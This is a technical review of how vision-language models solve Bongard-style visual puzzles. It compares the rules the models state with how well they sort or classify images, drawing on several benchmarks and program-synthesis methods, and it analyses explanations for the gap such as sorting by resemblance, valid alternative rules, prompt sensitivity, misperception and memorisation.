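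*BMRS* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that newer models have become much better at stating rules about photographs. Its 122 problems use satellite and aerial images. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated 89.3% of the rules and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.9%, while 113 people averaged 74.5% on samples of up to 20 problems. The best open model, Qwen-3-VL, stated 42.6%. Many of the rules draw broad distinctions, such as boats versus aircraft, but ChatGPT also stated 85% of the 26 rules about position and orientation. People stated just over half of those, and Qwen-3-VL stated 8%.

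*BMRS* has no sorting test, so it can't show whether these models would also place new images correctly. A model could also earn full marks for an answer too vague to sort by. For rules about where an object is in the frame, the judge model is instructed to accept "on different sides of the picture" as correct, even though that answer doesn't say which group has the object on which side.

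## Making a model sort by the rule it has stated

A model that sorts photographs and also states a rule may have sorted them by something else. One remedy is to build the classifier so that every placement has to pass through the rule. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2018), in *Learning with Latent Language*, did this with neural networks that they trained themselves. They first trained an interpreter, a network that receives a description and an input, such as an image, and predicts whether the two match. The training problems came with descriptions in ordinary language. A new concept comes only with a few labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, so the system searches for the wording $w$ that gives the interpreter $f$ the smallest total error $L$ on them:

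$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i L\big(f(x_i, w),\, y_i\big).$$

The model then classifies new inputs with the wording $\hat{w}$, which is all it keeps from the examples. In image classification, text editing and reinforcement learning, systems built this way did better than systems without language. The wording determines the sort only through the interpreter, a network that can respond to a phrase in ways a human reader wouldn't expect.

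A system can also train on descriptions and then discard them, much as Wu and colleagues trained SNAIL to write out concepts alongside its sorting. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) compares this approach with keeping the description and sorting by it, using pictures of simple shapes. Both approaches classified 67% of the test images correctly, while a system trained without language classified 61% correctly. Andreas and colleagues had found an advantage in keeping the description. If there is no such advantage, the main reason to keep the description is that people can read it.

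### Asking for the rule first

Asking a vision-language model to state a rule before it answers does not guarantee that it will sort by that rule. The model still has all the images in its input when it answers, so it can write one rule and sort by another. Vaishnav and Tammet compared this kind of prompt with two alternatives on 500 queries from Bongard-OpenWorld, half of them positive.

With their direct prompt, the model gets the twelve examples and the query together, states a rule and labels the query. In their deductive design, the model first sees the twelve examples and writes a rule of at most 20 words, then labels the query image using only that rule. In the third design, componential analysis, the model describes every image separately, then works out a rule and labels the query from the descriptions alone. This is much like the Warsaw team's Descriptive prompt.

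| Design | GPT-4o, all queries | GPT-4o, positive | GPT-4o, negative | Gemini 2.0, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 80.0% | 93.6% | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Rule first, then rule and query only | 88.0% | 93.2% | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Written descriptions only | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% |

GPT-4o's gain from the two-step design came entirely from negative queries, where its errors fell from 84 to 43 out of 250. When GPT-4o had all the photographs, it may have accepted negative images that nearly fit the rule because they looked like the positives, whereas a written rule specifies the part that is missing.

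Only the two-step design makes the model put the concept into the rule. The second step doesn't include the examples, so anything the model learned from them has to fit into those 20 words. The query photograph probably doesn't give the answer away by itself, because GPT-4.1 scored near chance when Huang and colleagues showed it no examples. The design doesn't guarantee that the model applies the rule strictly, since the model still judges whether the photograph fits and can read the rule loosely.

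The design with the best scores has no guarantee of this kind. In componential analysis, the model has the descriptions of all thirteen images when it labels the query, so it can compare descriptions and ignore its own rule. There is some sign that this happens. Vaishnav and Tammet examined the 15 queries that both models got wrong in this design, and put three of the errors down to loose similarity-based reasoning that disregarded parts of the rule. They attribute the others to faulty rules, such as rules that were too general or left out a required object. (They count eleven of these, but the cases they list add up to twelve.)

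Vaishnav and Tammet measured the similarity between embeddings of each rule and each query description, but did not score the rules against the designer's. The similarity was about 6% higher for positive queries than for negative ones. This shows that the rules were related to the positive images, but a rule that was too broad could produce the same result.

A better check on GPT-4o's rules is whether other models can apply them. In one experiment, open models received only GPT-4o's rule and the query image. Pixtral 12B labelled 83.8% of the queries correctly, close to GPT-4o's own 88.0%, so the rules must have contained most of the information needed to sort the images, in a form that a different model could use. Llama-vision 11B scored 98.4% on positive queries but only 38.0% on negative ones, so it mostly answered "positive" whatever the rule.

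GPT-4o's 88.0% becomes 76% after correction for guessing. In the Warsaw study, the judges accepted at most 52 of GPT-4o's 100 rules for problems from the same dataset. The two studies used different samples and prompts, and the Warsaw judges also required a correct description of the right-hand side. Even so, the two figures suggest that a fair number of GPT-4o's rules were good enough to sort the images by, even though they didn't match the designer's.

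Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that perception holds the open models back, but their tables contradict the results they cite. They say Pixtral did about as well when it had to write its own descriptions, but it fell from 83.8% with GPT-4o's rules to 53.8% with its own descriptions. They also say the LLaVA models did much worse, but LLaVA-7B has identical scores in both tests, down to the split between positive and negative queries, which looks like a copying error. Even with correct scores, the comparison wouldn't isolate perception, because a model that receives GPT-4o's rule still has to look at the query but no longer has to find a rule. Pixtral's drop could come from finding the rule, from writing the descriptions or from both.

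### Programs that measure the drawing

Langenfeld and colleagues go further by turning the stated rule into computer code. In BP#11 the left-hand figures are elongated and the right-hand ones compact. People see the difference at once, and a program can measure it, for example with the usual formula for circularity,

$$c = \frac{4\pi \times \text{area}}{\text{perimeter}^2}.$$

A circle has a compactness score of 1, a square about 0.79, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide about 0.50. The hard part is choosing the threshold that separates elongated shapes from compact ones. Langenfeld and colleagues have the language model write the program without setting the threshold and suggest a range for it. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation then tries 15 values and keeps the one that classifies the labelled drawings best.

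For each rule, the model writes ten programs of this kind, using five labelled drawings from each side. If a program still makes mistakes after fitting, the model can revise it once. The system keeps programs that classify at least nine of the ten drawings correctly, and the highest-scoring ones vote on the two held-out drawings. If no program qualifies, the model looks at the labelled drawings and reasons about the held-out ones in words.

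The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the held-out drawings correctly when it had the designer's rule.

| Kind of rule | In words | Programs | Programs, then words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 90.4% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Number | 87.8% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Spatial relation | 74.4% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| All problems | 83.5% | 82.1% | 86.5% |

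Langenfeld and colleagues say the combined method improved results in nearly every category, but it did better than words alone in only three of five. Nearly all of the net gain came from spatial rules. The combined method classified 36 more drawings correctly overall, a gain of three points, and about 35 more on the 41 spatial problems, a gain of seven points. The spatial gain makes sense, because a rule like "the triangle is above the circle" is easy to compute from coordinates. Counting was harder to program, because in many of Bongard's number problems the kind of part to count changes from drawing to drawing.

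GPT-4o's reported overall scores are 77.5% using words, 72.7% using programs and 79.0% using both. The 79.0% doesn't fit the scores by category. There are 41 spatial, 7 sameness and 6 size problems, so the category scores for the combined method can't average more than about 77.5%, however the other 46 problems divide between concept and number. The words-only and combined figures may have been swapped in one of the tables, so it's unclear whether programs helped GPT-4o.

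The programs' scores may also be slightly too high. Each prompt includes an example program, chosen from 59 ready-made ones because its problem has the most similar rule. Unless the system leaves out the problem being tested, the example could be a program for that same problem.

When a program does the sorting, it is clear what produced the answer, because anyone can read the code, run it on a drawing and get the same label. But people read the rule as a sentence, and the system checks only that the program fits the labelled drawings, not that it applies the rule in the sentence.

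Ten drawings are a weak check on whether a program measures the right property. If a program measures something irrelevant and so ranks the drawings at random, five positives and five negatives can come in 252 orders, and in 10 of these a well-placed threshold makes at most one mistake. An irrelevant program would therefore qualify about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten independent irrelevant programs would qualify about 33% of the time. These figures overstate the risk, because the model's programs are attempts at a particular rule, but the decision tree that separated BP#71 by small differences in perimeter shows that accidental fits occur. Testing on held-out drawings exposes some accidental fits, because an irrelevant program should sort only about half of those drawings correctly.

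When no program qualifies, the fallback does not guarantee that the model sorts by the rule, because the model sees labelled examples again and may compare drawings instead.

### Finding the rules, and the claim about people

To solve a problem from scratch, the system has the model propose twelve rules, then scores each one using the programs and the fallback. On BP#2 to BP#100, this raised the number of correct rules from 44 to 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 24 to 31 for GPT-4o. Langenfeld and colleagues write that Claude's 51 exceeds average human accuracy and that, as far as they know, it is the first result to do so.

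The human average of 47 problems comes from the online participants in the Darmstadt study, who were free to give up early. The claim holds by four problems for that average, but it does not hold for the five best participants.

The system also had more help than the online participants, who had only BP#1 as an example. For half of its proposals, the prompt contained the designer's rules for the three preceding problems, and for the other half it contained the rules for three random ones. Bongard's problems come in runs on related ideas, so a neighbour's rule can be a strong hint. For BP#37, the system answered "The triangle is positioned above the circle", which is word for word its accepted answer to BP#36. The designer's rule for BP#36 was among the examples it was given for BP#37, so the prompt nearly contained the answer. Without the system, Claude had got both problems wrong.

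The answers also had to meet different standards. Participants wrote a rule for each side, while the system needed only one rule that separates them. But both raters had to approve the system's rules. If one rater's approval had been enough, the system would have scored 61.

The gain over plain Claude is uncertain. In the published answers for the first 91 problems, the system solved 12 that Claude alone missed and missed 6 that Claude alone solved. If the system made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

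Memorisation could also have raised the scores. To test for it, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positive and negative sides, supplied the rule and had the models classify the drawings again. Accuracy barely changed (83.5% to 83.8% for Claude), which is some evidence that the models had not memorised labels for particular drawings. Because the test supplies the rules, it gives little evidence about whether Claude remembers them.

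Claude stated the rule of BP#8 both with and without the system, although none of the eight models in the Darmstadt study had done so. The prompts here use the terms positive and negative examples rather than left and right groups, which removes one possible source of confusion. This change can't fully explain Claude's success, because GPT-4o still failed BP#8 with the system.

The system's answer to BP#75 shows how much a stated rule can differ from the way the images are sorted. In the left-hand drawings, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc, so the arc opens towards the triangle. The system's chosen rule was that the arc opens away from it. Taken literally, this rule would put every drawing on the wrong side, so almost any other rule should have been chosen ahead of it. A program written for the rule may have fitted the drawings by computing something else, or the model may have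 misread the drawings when it applied the rule in words. Langenfeld and colleagues trace the failure to the proposal stage, because none of the proposed rules contained the right concept, although the model could recognise triangles and concavity separately.

### Programs that query a vision-language model

The programs for Bongard's drawings rely on geometry, which is little help in deciding whether a photograph shows a birthday cake. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, which the Darmstadt group presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, keeps the logic in a program but uses a vision-language model to identify what is in each image.

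In one of its examples, every positive image shows a birthday cake with candles. A vision-language model asked directly for the rule answers that all positive images contain at least one candle. This is true, but a negative image also contains candles, so the rule doesn't separate the groups.

The program-based method first prompts the same model for the objects, properties and actions that matter in these images. The model suggests objects such as "birthday cake", "candles" and "person", properties such as "colorful" and "lit", and actions such as "blow". It then uses these words to list what each image contains, one image at a time. For the first image, the list might be "birthday cake" and "colorful candles".

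Next, a weight for each word $e$ tells the search which words to try first:

$$w(e) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}},$$

where $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of positive and negative images whose lists include the word, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of positive images. The first factor favours words that occur in most positives, and the second favours words that are rare in negatives. A word found in all six positives and one negative gets 6/6 × 6/7 = 0.86, which is the weight that "birthday cake" has in the example. "Person" gets 0.08, as a word would if it occurred in one positive and one negative.

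A search procedure then has ten seconds to combine these words with operations such as *and*, *not* and counting. It ranks the resulting programs by how many labelled images they classify correctly and uses the weights to break ties. The winning program is

`(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles) (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake))`

To classify a new image, the program calls `get_objects`, which has the vision-language model list the objects it detects. The program then just checks whether both words are on the list.

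The next table compares five open models on new images, first with direct prompting and then with programs. CLEVR-Hans3 consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects, and its rules combine several properties.

| Model | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.5 → 77.7 | 59.2 → 67.5 | 47.2 → 53.9 | 48.3 → 74.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 66.9 → 74.3 | 62.5 → 64.7 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 48.3 → 73.3 |
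| Kimi-VL | 59.8 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 | 46.4 → 52.5 | 50.0 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 → 68.8 | 66.2 → 62.9 | 49.7 → 49.2 | 46.1 → 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.0 → 74.5 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 55.8 → 58.3 | 50.0 → 66.1 |

All figures are percentages, and chance is 50%. The average gain was about 9 points on Bongard-HOI and 27 on CLEVR-Hans3, but only 1 on Bongard-OpenWorld and 3 on Bongard-RWR. The large gain on CLEVR-Hans3 comes from only three rules. On a fifth dataset, COCOLogic, which has ten logical rules about everyday photographs, programs helped three models and hurt two.

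The method sometimes found an abstract rule. For one Bongard-RWR problem, Qwen3-VL answered the direct prompt with a rule about abundance or surplus and put both new images on the positive side. With programs, it found that every positive image contains something round, and it sorted both images correctly. But scores on Bongard-RWR mostly stayed close to chance. The search can only combine features that the model reports, and the current version doesn't track individual objects, which limits its use for spatial relations.

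On Bongard-OpenWorld, the researchers blame wrongly labelled images for many failures. The search looked for a program that fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and that program then failed on the new images. Direct prompting tended to produce loose rules that could accommodate a wrong label.

Using programs also compared well with extended reasoning. On COCOLogic, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 81.8% with programs, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 78.5% without programs and produced nearly seven times as much text. The three-point difference comes from one run on ten rules, so the reduction in text is the more reliable result.

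A person can test whether these classifiers sort by the rule by editing it. On CLEVR-Hans3, some of Qwen3-VL's programs relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to go with the right answer in the examples. When the researchers deleted those two words from the vocabulary, accuracy rose by 13.3 points. InternVL3 seldom reported the size of objects, so the researchers added a function that queries size directly, and accuracy rose to 96%. When a model is prompted directly, changing the rule it states may not change how it sorts the images.

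A program can sort the images by a rule other than the one the designer intended. For "carrying surfboard", InternVL3-14B found a program from 20 examples that required only that someone be holding something, which fitted nearly all 20. From 100 examples, it found one that also required walking and a surfboard. Direct prompting did not benefit from the extra examples.

The program proves that an image went to the positive side because the model's list from `get_objects` included both "candles" and "birthday cake", but why the model listed those words is still hidden. It may have listed "birthday cake" because it saw balloons and a party table rather than a cake. The researchers also found lists that left out properties the model had evidently perceived, and about 13% of Kimi-VL's lists on COCOLogic were malformed. These errors are easier to trace than a wrong answer to a direct prompt, since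 a person can compare each list with its image.

### Newer models and a test by drawing

A search in October 2026 found no score on Bongard's original hundred problems for any frontier model released that year. The highest score it found was 64, which Wüst and colleagues report for GPT-5 when it stated rules directly, without programs.

The closest recent evidence comes from *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026), which tested GPT-6-Sol on a new set of computer-drawn problems built from 62 basic rules. On problems that combine two of these rules, the model picked the right answer from a list 84% of the time but stated the rule correctly only 5% of the time. On the other problems, the figures were 69% and 21%.

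The stating scores depend on a small judge model, Qwen3.5-2B, whose verdicts matched people's on 94% of 400 answers. This figure does little to confirm the low scores, though they may be accurate. If only 5% of the answers to the combined problems were right, a judge that rejected every answer would match people's verdicts 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's own rule was good enough to act on. They trained a small model to state rules and, separately, to write programs that draw new scenes from a rule. The model first stated a rule for a problem, then wrote a drawing program from that statement. As in the two-step design of Vaishnav and Tammet, the second step used only the words from the first step, not the original images. Each program had to draw six scenes that satisfied the true rule and six that violated it, and an automatic checker marked every scene.

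For basic rules, programs written from the reference rule sorted 79% of the scenes correctly, compared with 39% for programs written from the model's own rule. For combined rules, the figures were 50% and 21%. Programs that failed to run scored zero, and those written from the model's own rules failed more often. Among the basic-rule programs that ran, about 89% of scenes were correct with the reference rule and 56% with the model's own. The 56% may still overstate the model's performance, because a program built on the wrong rule can get many of the six violating scenes right by accident.

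The difference must come from the wording, since nothing else changed. Some of the rules were presumably wrong. Others may have been right but phrased differently from the descriptions used in training, which would help explain why the share of programs that ran fell from 89% to 70%.

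## Why a model can sort correctly and state the wrong rule

The table sets out the best published scores by type of image. The two scores in a row may come from different models.

| Images | Study | Best stating score | Best sorting or applying score | Chance level for that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI photographs | Warsaw | 45% | 99%, sorting a pair | 50% |
| Bongard-OpenWorld photographs | Warsaw | 57% | 96%, sorting a pair | 50% |
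| Bongard-OpenWorld photographs | Wu and colleagues | Word overlap only | 64%, sorting one image | 50% |
| Bongard-OpenWorld photographs | Vaishnav and Tammet | Not scored | 93.6%, sorting one image from descriptions | 50% |
| Bongard's drawings | Warsaw | 22% | 75%, sorting a pair | 50% |
| Bongard's drawings | Darmstadt | 43% | 30%, applying a given rule to all twelve | 0.02% |
| Bongard's drawings | Langenfeld and colleagues | 51% | 86.5%, applying a given rule to one drawing | 50% |
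| Bongard-RWR photographs | Warsaw | 22% | 43%, sorting a pair | 25% to 50% |
| Bongard-RWR+ generated images | Pawlonka and colleagues | Word overlap only | 70%, sorting one image from descriptions | 50% |

Only the four Warsaw rows measure the gap between stating and sorting, because in them the same models did both tasks on the same problems and had to find the rule themselves. Those rows can also be compared with one another, though Bongard-RWR needs some caution because models seem to have put both images on the same side. In the Darmstadt row and the one below it, the second score is for applying a rule the tester supplied. The 30% and the 86.5% look far apart mainly because one test requires twelve correct answers and the other counts each drawing separately.

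All the models in the Warsaw rows date from 2024, so the explanations below may not apply to newer ones.

### Sorting by resemblance

A person can put a photograph in the right pile because it looks like the others there, without working out what they share. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas, 2023) shows how far classifiers that produce no language can get this way.

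The classifiers use features from an image encoder, as do the few-shot learners that Wu and colleagues tested. The simplest assigns a new image to the side whose average features are closer to the image's own. Another, a support vector machine (SVM), finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sides.

These methods do poorly when all twelve images have something prominent in common. In one Bongard-HOI problem the concept is reading a laptop, and the negative photographs show people doing other things with laptops. The laptop makes every image look like every other. Raghuraman and colleagues therefore rescale each feature $f$ using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the twelve labelled images:

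$$f' = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes what the twelve images share, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences that remain. The paper's most elaborate system, SVM-Mimic, trains a transformer to predict the SVM's boundary from only some of the labelled images, so it learns what boundaries in such problems tend to look like.

| Classifier | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-LOGO | Bongard's drawings |
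|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer average | 68.9% | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| Nearer average, rescaled | 71.1% | 73.0% | 57.8% |
| SVM, rescaled | 71.0% | 74.0% | 61.3% |
| SVM-Mimic | 72.5% | 75.3% | 60.8% |
| SVM-Mimic, encoder tuned on Bongard-HOI | 76.4% | – | – |
| People | 91.4% | 83.0% (amateurs), 94.0% (experts) | – |

Each score is for sorting one image at a time, where chance is 50%. The last column covers about 200 drawn problems, made up of Bongard's original hundred and later additions.

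On photographs, the first three classifiers reached about 70% using CLIP's unmodified features and no training on Bongard problems. CLIP learned from captions, but such training isn't necessary for this result, since DINO, which learned from images alone, did slightly better, with 73.9% for the rescaled average. Some labels in the Bongard-HOI test set are wrong, which lowers every score, including the human one.

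The results on drawings give weaker support to the idea that resemblance is enough to sort the images. CLIP did badly on abstract shapes, so the team trained an encoder on Bongard-LOGO's 9,300 training problems to give images from the same side similar features. Even with this training, the classifiers scored only 7 to 11 points above chance on Bongard's own drawings, which the encoder had not seen.

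Raghuraman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the Bongard-LOGO problems. It scored 65.0%, slightly below the nearer-average classifier, so it could have reached that score without finding any rules.

To compare these figures with the Warsaw scores, we have to allow for the difference in format. A classifier that sees two images and knows that they belong to different sides can put the more positive-looking one on the positive side. If its scores for the two kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of $p_1$ on single images becomes

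$$p_2 = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\big)$$

on pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Bongard-HOI, the range from 68.9% to 76.4% becomes 76% to 85%. For the drawings, 57.5% to 61.3% becomes 61% to 66%.

Suppose a model sorts correctly whenever it can state the rule, and sorts every other pair by resemblance at those rates. The next table compares the sorting scores this would produce with the models' actual scores. The predicted scores are based on each model's Descriptive score on Bongard-HOI, which was 40 to 45 rules out of 100, and its best stating score on the drawings.

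| Model | Bongard-HOI, expected | Bongard-HOI, actual | Drawings, expected | Drawings, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 to 91 | 99 | 69 to 73 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 to 92 | 92 | 66 to 71 | 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 to 91 | 95 | 69 to 73 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 to 91 | 99 | 69 to 73 | 75 |

On the drawings, a mixture of stated rules and crude resemblance can account for every score. That's a little surprising, given how poorly the classifiers did there, but the models didn't do very well either. On Bongard-HOI, GPT-4o and Claude did better than this mixture predicts. A model with 91% accuracy would get at least 99 out of 100 right only about once in a thousand tries. A better image encoder might account for the difference. But the problems whose rules a model can't state are probably also harder to sort by resemblance, which would make the predicted scores too high.

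Bongard-OpenWorld is the best evidence against the explanation that models sort by similarity. Wu and colleagues chose test images that look unlike the other images on their side, so a similarity baseline scored far below chance. Claude and Gemini still placed 96% of the pairs correctly. They may have used some richer kind of similarity, but it can't have been the kind that an ordinary image encoder measures.

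To test whether a model sorts by rule or by resemblance, each problem would need two pairs of new images. In the first pair, each image would fit the rule of its side and resemble the other images on that side. In the second, each would fit one side's rule but resemble the other side's images. A model that sorts by resemblance should do well on the first pair and score below chance on the second. Testers should measure resemblance with the tested model's own encoder where they have access to it, since similarity scores may differ between encoders.

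### True rules that the key does not contain

A model may also sort the images correctly by one rule but be marked wrong for stating it, because the designer had a different rule in mind. For any twelve images, many rules can produce the same sorting. Depeweg and colleagues built a program that illustrates this difficulty because it has to choose among such rules.

The program writes rules in a small formal language with words such as "circles", "outline" and "inside". It then ranks each rule $R$ by its probability given the twelve example images $E$:

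$$P(R \mid E) \propto P(E \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The first factor is 1 if the rule separates the two sides and 0 if it doesn't, so it is the same for every successful rule. Successful rules differ only in the second factor, which is higher for short rules and rules that reuse the same parts. The program also discards any rule that mentions something absent from the images, because if Bongard had meant "circles or triangles", he would have drawn at least one of each.

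Depeweg and colleagues ran the program on the 39 problems whose solutions they thought its language could express, and judged 35 solved. In the other four, the program ranked a shorter rule above the intended one, though in two of these they thought the shorter rule was arguably just as valid. In BP#27, for example, the intended rule compares the numbers of solid and outline figures. The program's top-ranked rule for the right-hand side was that there are more outline figures than circles, which is true of all six drawings on the right and none on the left, though few people would think of it.

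Preferring shorter rules doesn't always lead to the rule a person would choose. In BP#41, where outline circles lie on a straight line, the program gave equal probability to "outline circles" and "outline figures" because the two rules are equally long. Bongard's solution mentions circles, but the authors accepted both rules because every figure in the problem is a circle.

The features worth mentioning in an image also depend on the other images in the problem. Małkiński and colleagues cite Linhares's *A Glimpse at the Metaphysics of Bongard Problems* (2000) for the point that a solver can't settle on a description of an image before considering the problem it belongs to. Their example is BP#31, "one line | two lines". The left-hand drawings alone might suggest curves or an object in the centre, and the number of lines becomes relevant only when they are compared with the right-hand drawings.

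Judge models differ in which departures from the answer key they accept. In the examples given to the Darmstadt judge, "circle | non-circle" is wrong when the key is "circle | triangle", but "square top | square bottom" is accepted for "square on top of circle | circle on top of square". So the judge more readily accepts an answer that leaves out detail than one that describes one side only as the negation of the other. In BP#24, the key is a circle against no circle, so the same negation is correct.

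Near-duplicate rules cause similar trouble in the rule-choosing test. BP#11 contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, and BP#12 does the same for the shapes' convex hulls, the outlines a rubber band would make around them. In tests by Wüst and colleagues, o1 stated the rule of BP#12 in all three runs and classified all twelve drawings correctly, but never picked that rule from the list of a hundred. It may well have picked BP#11's rule, which would have been a sensible answer.

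Judging by the program's rival rules, models may lose points this way on 2 to 4 problems in 39 (5% to 10%), where a reasonable solver might prefer a competing rule. That fits the marking by Langenfeld and colleagues, whose system would have gained ten problems if one rater's approval had been enough. Both figures are for drawings, and the loss could be larger on photographs. On Bongard-OpenWorld, GPT-4o's corrected score was 76% when it sorted by its own written rules, but the Warsaw judges accepted at most 52% of its rules. Rules that were good enough to sort by but didn't match the key could account for up to the full 24-point gap.

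Many wrong answers, such as those about curved lines in BP#8, aren't rival rules. Strict marking also can't explain why Claude rejected 63 of the designers' 100 rules for Bongard-OpenWorld, because that test used no judge.

Testers could settle this by having people apply each rejected rule to all twelve labelled images and the two new ones. A rule that sorts all fourteen correctly is a valid alternative to the designer's, and the model deserves credit for it. Testers would then need the answer key only to judge whether the model understood what the designer meant to convey, which is a separate skill.

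### What the prompt draws out

On Bongard-HOI, Claude stated 5 of 100 rules with the Direct prompt and 44 with the Descriptive one. The other three proprietary models stated between 22 and 35 with the Direct prompt and between 40 and 45 with the Descriptive one. The four models therefore differed much more in how they responded to the Direct prompt than in how many rules they could state.

Like the Direct prompt, the sorting test showed Claude the photographs without having it describe each one first, and Claude placed 99 pairs correctly. It had enough information to sort the photographs but didn't derive the designer's rule from it. The Direct prompt's failure therefore can't be explained by an inability to interpret twelve photographs at once.

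On the drawings, the prompt made much less difference, and no model stated more than 22 rules correctly with any of the seven strategies. If poor prompting were the main problem there, one of the strategies should have helped more. The 56 combinations of model and prompt together solved 89 of the Bongard-HOI problems but only 54 of the drawn ones, though the number of attempts somewhat inflates both totals.

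Sensitivity to the prompt also casts doubt on the claim that a model has identified the rule but fails to state it. The descriptions may have helped Claude find rules it had missed. If so, it had originally sorted the photographs by something else.

Grading the concepts that the models wrote down in the Warsaw sorting test would show whether elicitation is the right explanation. If most of the concepts match the designers' rules, it is. If not, the models sorted the images without those rules.

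### Misread images

Some features are hard for these models to see. When Wüst and colleagues asked which way each spiral in BP#16 turns, the eight models were right 44% to 64% of the time, close to guessing. No model stated the rule in any run, but six of the eight picked it from a list of ten in all three runs, and o1 also picked it every time from the list of a hundred. Presumably they noticed the spirals and looked for the rule that mentioned them, without being able to tell which way the spirals turned.

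Every model failed on the same ten of Bongard's hundred problems in every task the Darmstadt team set. Most of these problems concern spatial relations, such as whether the points inside a figure lie on a line (BP#42). Poor perception is the natural explanation for these failures, but a model could also detect the points well enough and never check whether they line up.

Poor perception should lower both scores, but it can lower stating scores more, because a rule has to hold for all twelve images while sorting involves only two new ones. Suppose a model reads the relevant feature correctly in 92% of photographs and rejects any rule that seems to have an exception. It would accept a true rule only 37% of the time (0.92¹²), but by the formula for pairs given earlier, it would still sort 98% of pairs correctly.

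Those figures are very close to Claude's on Bongard-OpenWorld, where it accepted 37 of 100 true rules and sorted 96 pairs correctly. On Bongard-HOI it accepted 32 rules, which would imply 91% accuracy per photograph and about 97% on pairs. It sorted 99 pairs correctly. A few misread photographs and a strict standard could therefore explain why Claude rejected rules for problems it sorted correctly. The match doesn't prove this explanation. The explanation also can't account for all of Claude's failures to state rules, because with written descriptions Claude stated 53 of the Bongard-OpenWorld rules, more than it had accepted when it was shown them.

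Replacing the images with accurate descriptions written by people would test the role of perception. If a model then stated as many rules as it could sort by, misreading the images had caused the gap. But people tend to write down the details that matter. Depeweg and colleagues mention an older program, RF4, that solved 41 of Bongard's hundred problems after its makers had translated the drawings into logical formulas by hand. They suspect that the makers left out the many true but irrelevant facts about each drawing, and that this made the rules much easier to find. To avoid this in a new test, the people writing the descriptions should see one image at a time and not know the rule.

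### Stating a rule without being able to apply it

Some models also stated the correct rule but sorted the drawings poorly. Besides BP#18, the problem about figures with a neck, o1 did this on BP#14, where it stated the rule in all three runs but classified only half of the drawings correctly. On BP#75, the problem about which side of an arc a triangle is on, Gemini 2.0 Flash stated the rule in two of three runs but classified only 39% of the drawings correctly.

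One explanation is that the models remembered the solutions, which are all on a public website. Wüst and colleagues used a high-resolution version of the drawings that is less widely distributed than the usual one, but this would not stop a model from using a solution it had read as text.

Memory would explain some of o1's more surprising successes, but they are weak evidence for it, because a model that knows geometrical terms well could also find the rules by looking at the images. None of the 20 people in the Darmstadt study stated the rule of BP#4, "convex | nonconvex", while o1 stated it in two of three runs. o1 also solved 16 problems that no more than half of the participants solved.

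The failures are harder to explain by memory. The solution to BP#8 is short and appears on the same web page as the others, yet all eight models missed it every time. A model that remembered a solution should also recognise it in a list. As expected, o1 picked the rule of BP#18 from a list of a hundred in all three runs, but it picked the rule of BP#14 in only one, although it had stated that rule every time. If o1 relied on memory at all, that memory was incomplete.

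A low score for applying a rule can also come from the test itself. In BP#1, the easiest problem in the collection, the left-hand drawings are empty and the right-hand ones are not. o1 stated the rule every time but sorted only 8 of the 12 drawings correctly. It could probably tell a blank square from a drawing, since seven other models got 97% or more. Perhaps it misinterpreted the question or mishandled blank images.

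Rules about size are also hard to apply to a single drawing, because it gives no standard of comparison. In BP#2, "large figures | small figures", o1 classified 75% of the drawings correctly and InternVL2.5 61%. The program by Depeweg and colleagues avoids this difficulty by measuring each figure against all the others in the same puzzle, but the Darmstadt applying test removed those other figures. BP#14 is also a size problem, so o1 may have understood its rule but had nothing to measure the drawings against.

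To test whether a model is remembering an answer or working it out from the images, a tester could keep most of a familiar puzzle and change its answer. If the left-hand side of BP#6 still shows triangles but the right-hand side now shows triangles of another size, "triangles | quadrangles" is false, and a model that still gives that answer is reciting it. New drawings for the old rules would also help, since a model that was using the images should do about as well on them. *RuleForge* partly does this, because its drawings are newly generated. GPT-6-Sol stated 21% of the single rules in *RuleForge*, while the older GPT-5 had stated 64% of Bongard's. We would expect a drop like this if models remember Bongard's puzzles, but the two sets have different rules and different judges, so the drop may have nothing to do with memory.

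### How much each explanation can cover

Claude had the widest gaps between sorting the images and stating the rule, so its scores best show how much of the gap the explanations can account for. The figures below are in percentage points, and the sorting scores are corrected for guessing.

| | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard's drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the Direct prompt | 93 | 82 | 37 |
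| Closed by a better prompt | 39 | 43 | 9 |
| Remaining gap | 54 | 39 | 28 |
| What resemblance could cover | 29 to 39 | 0 to 18 | 16 to 25 |
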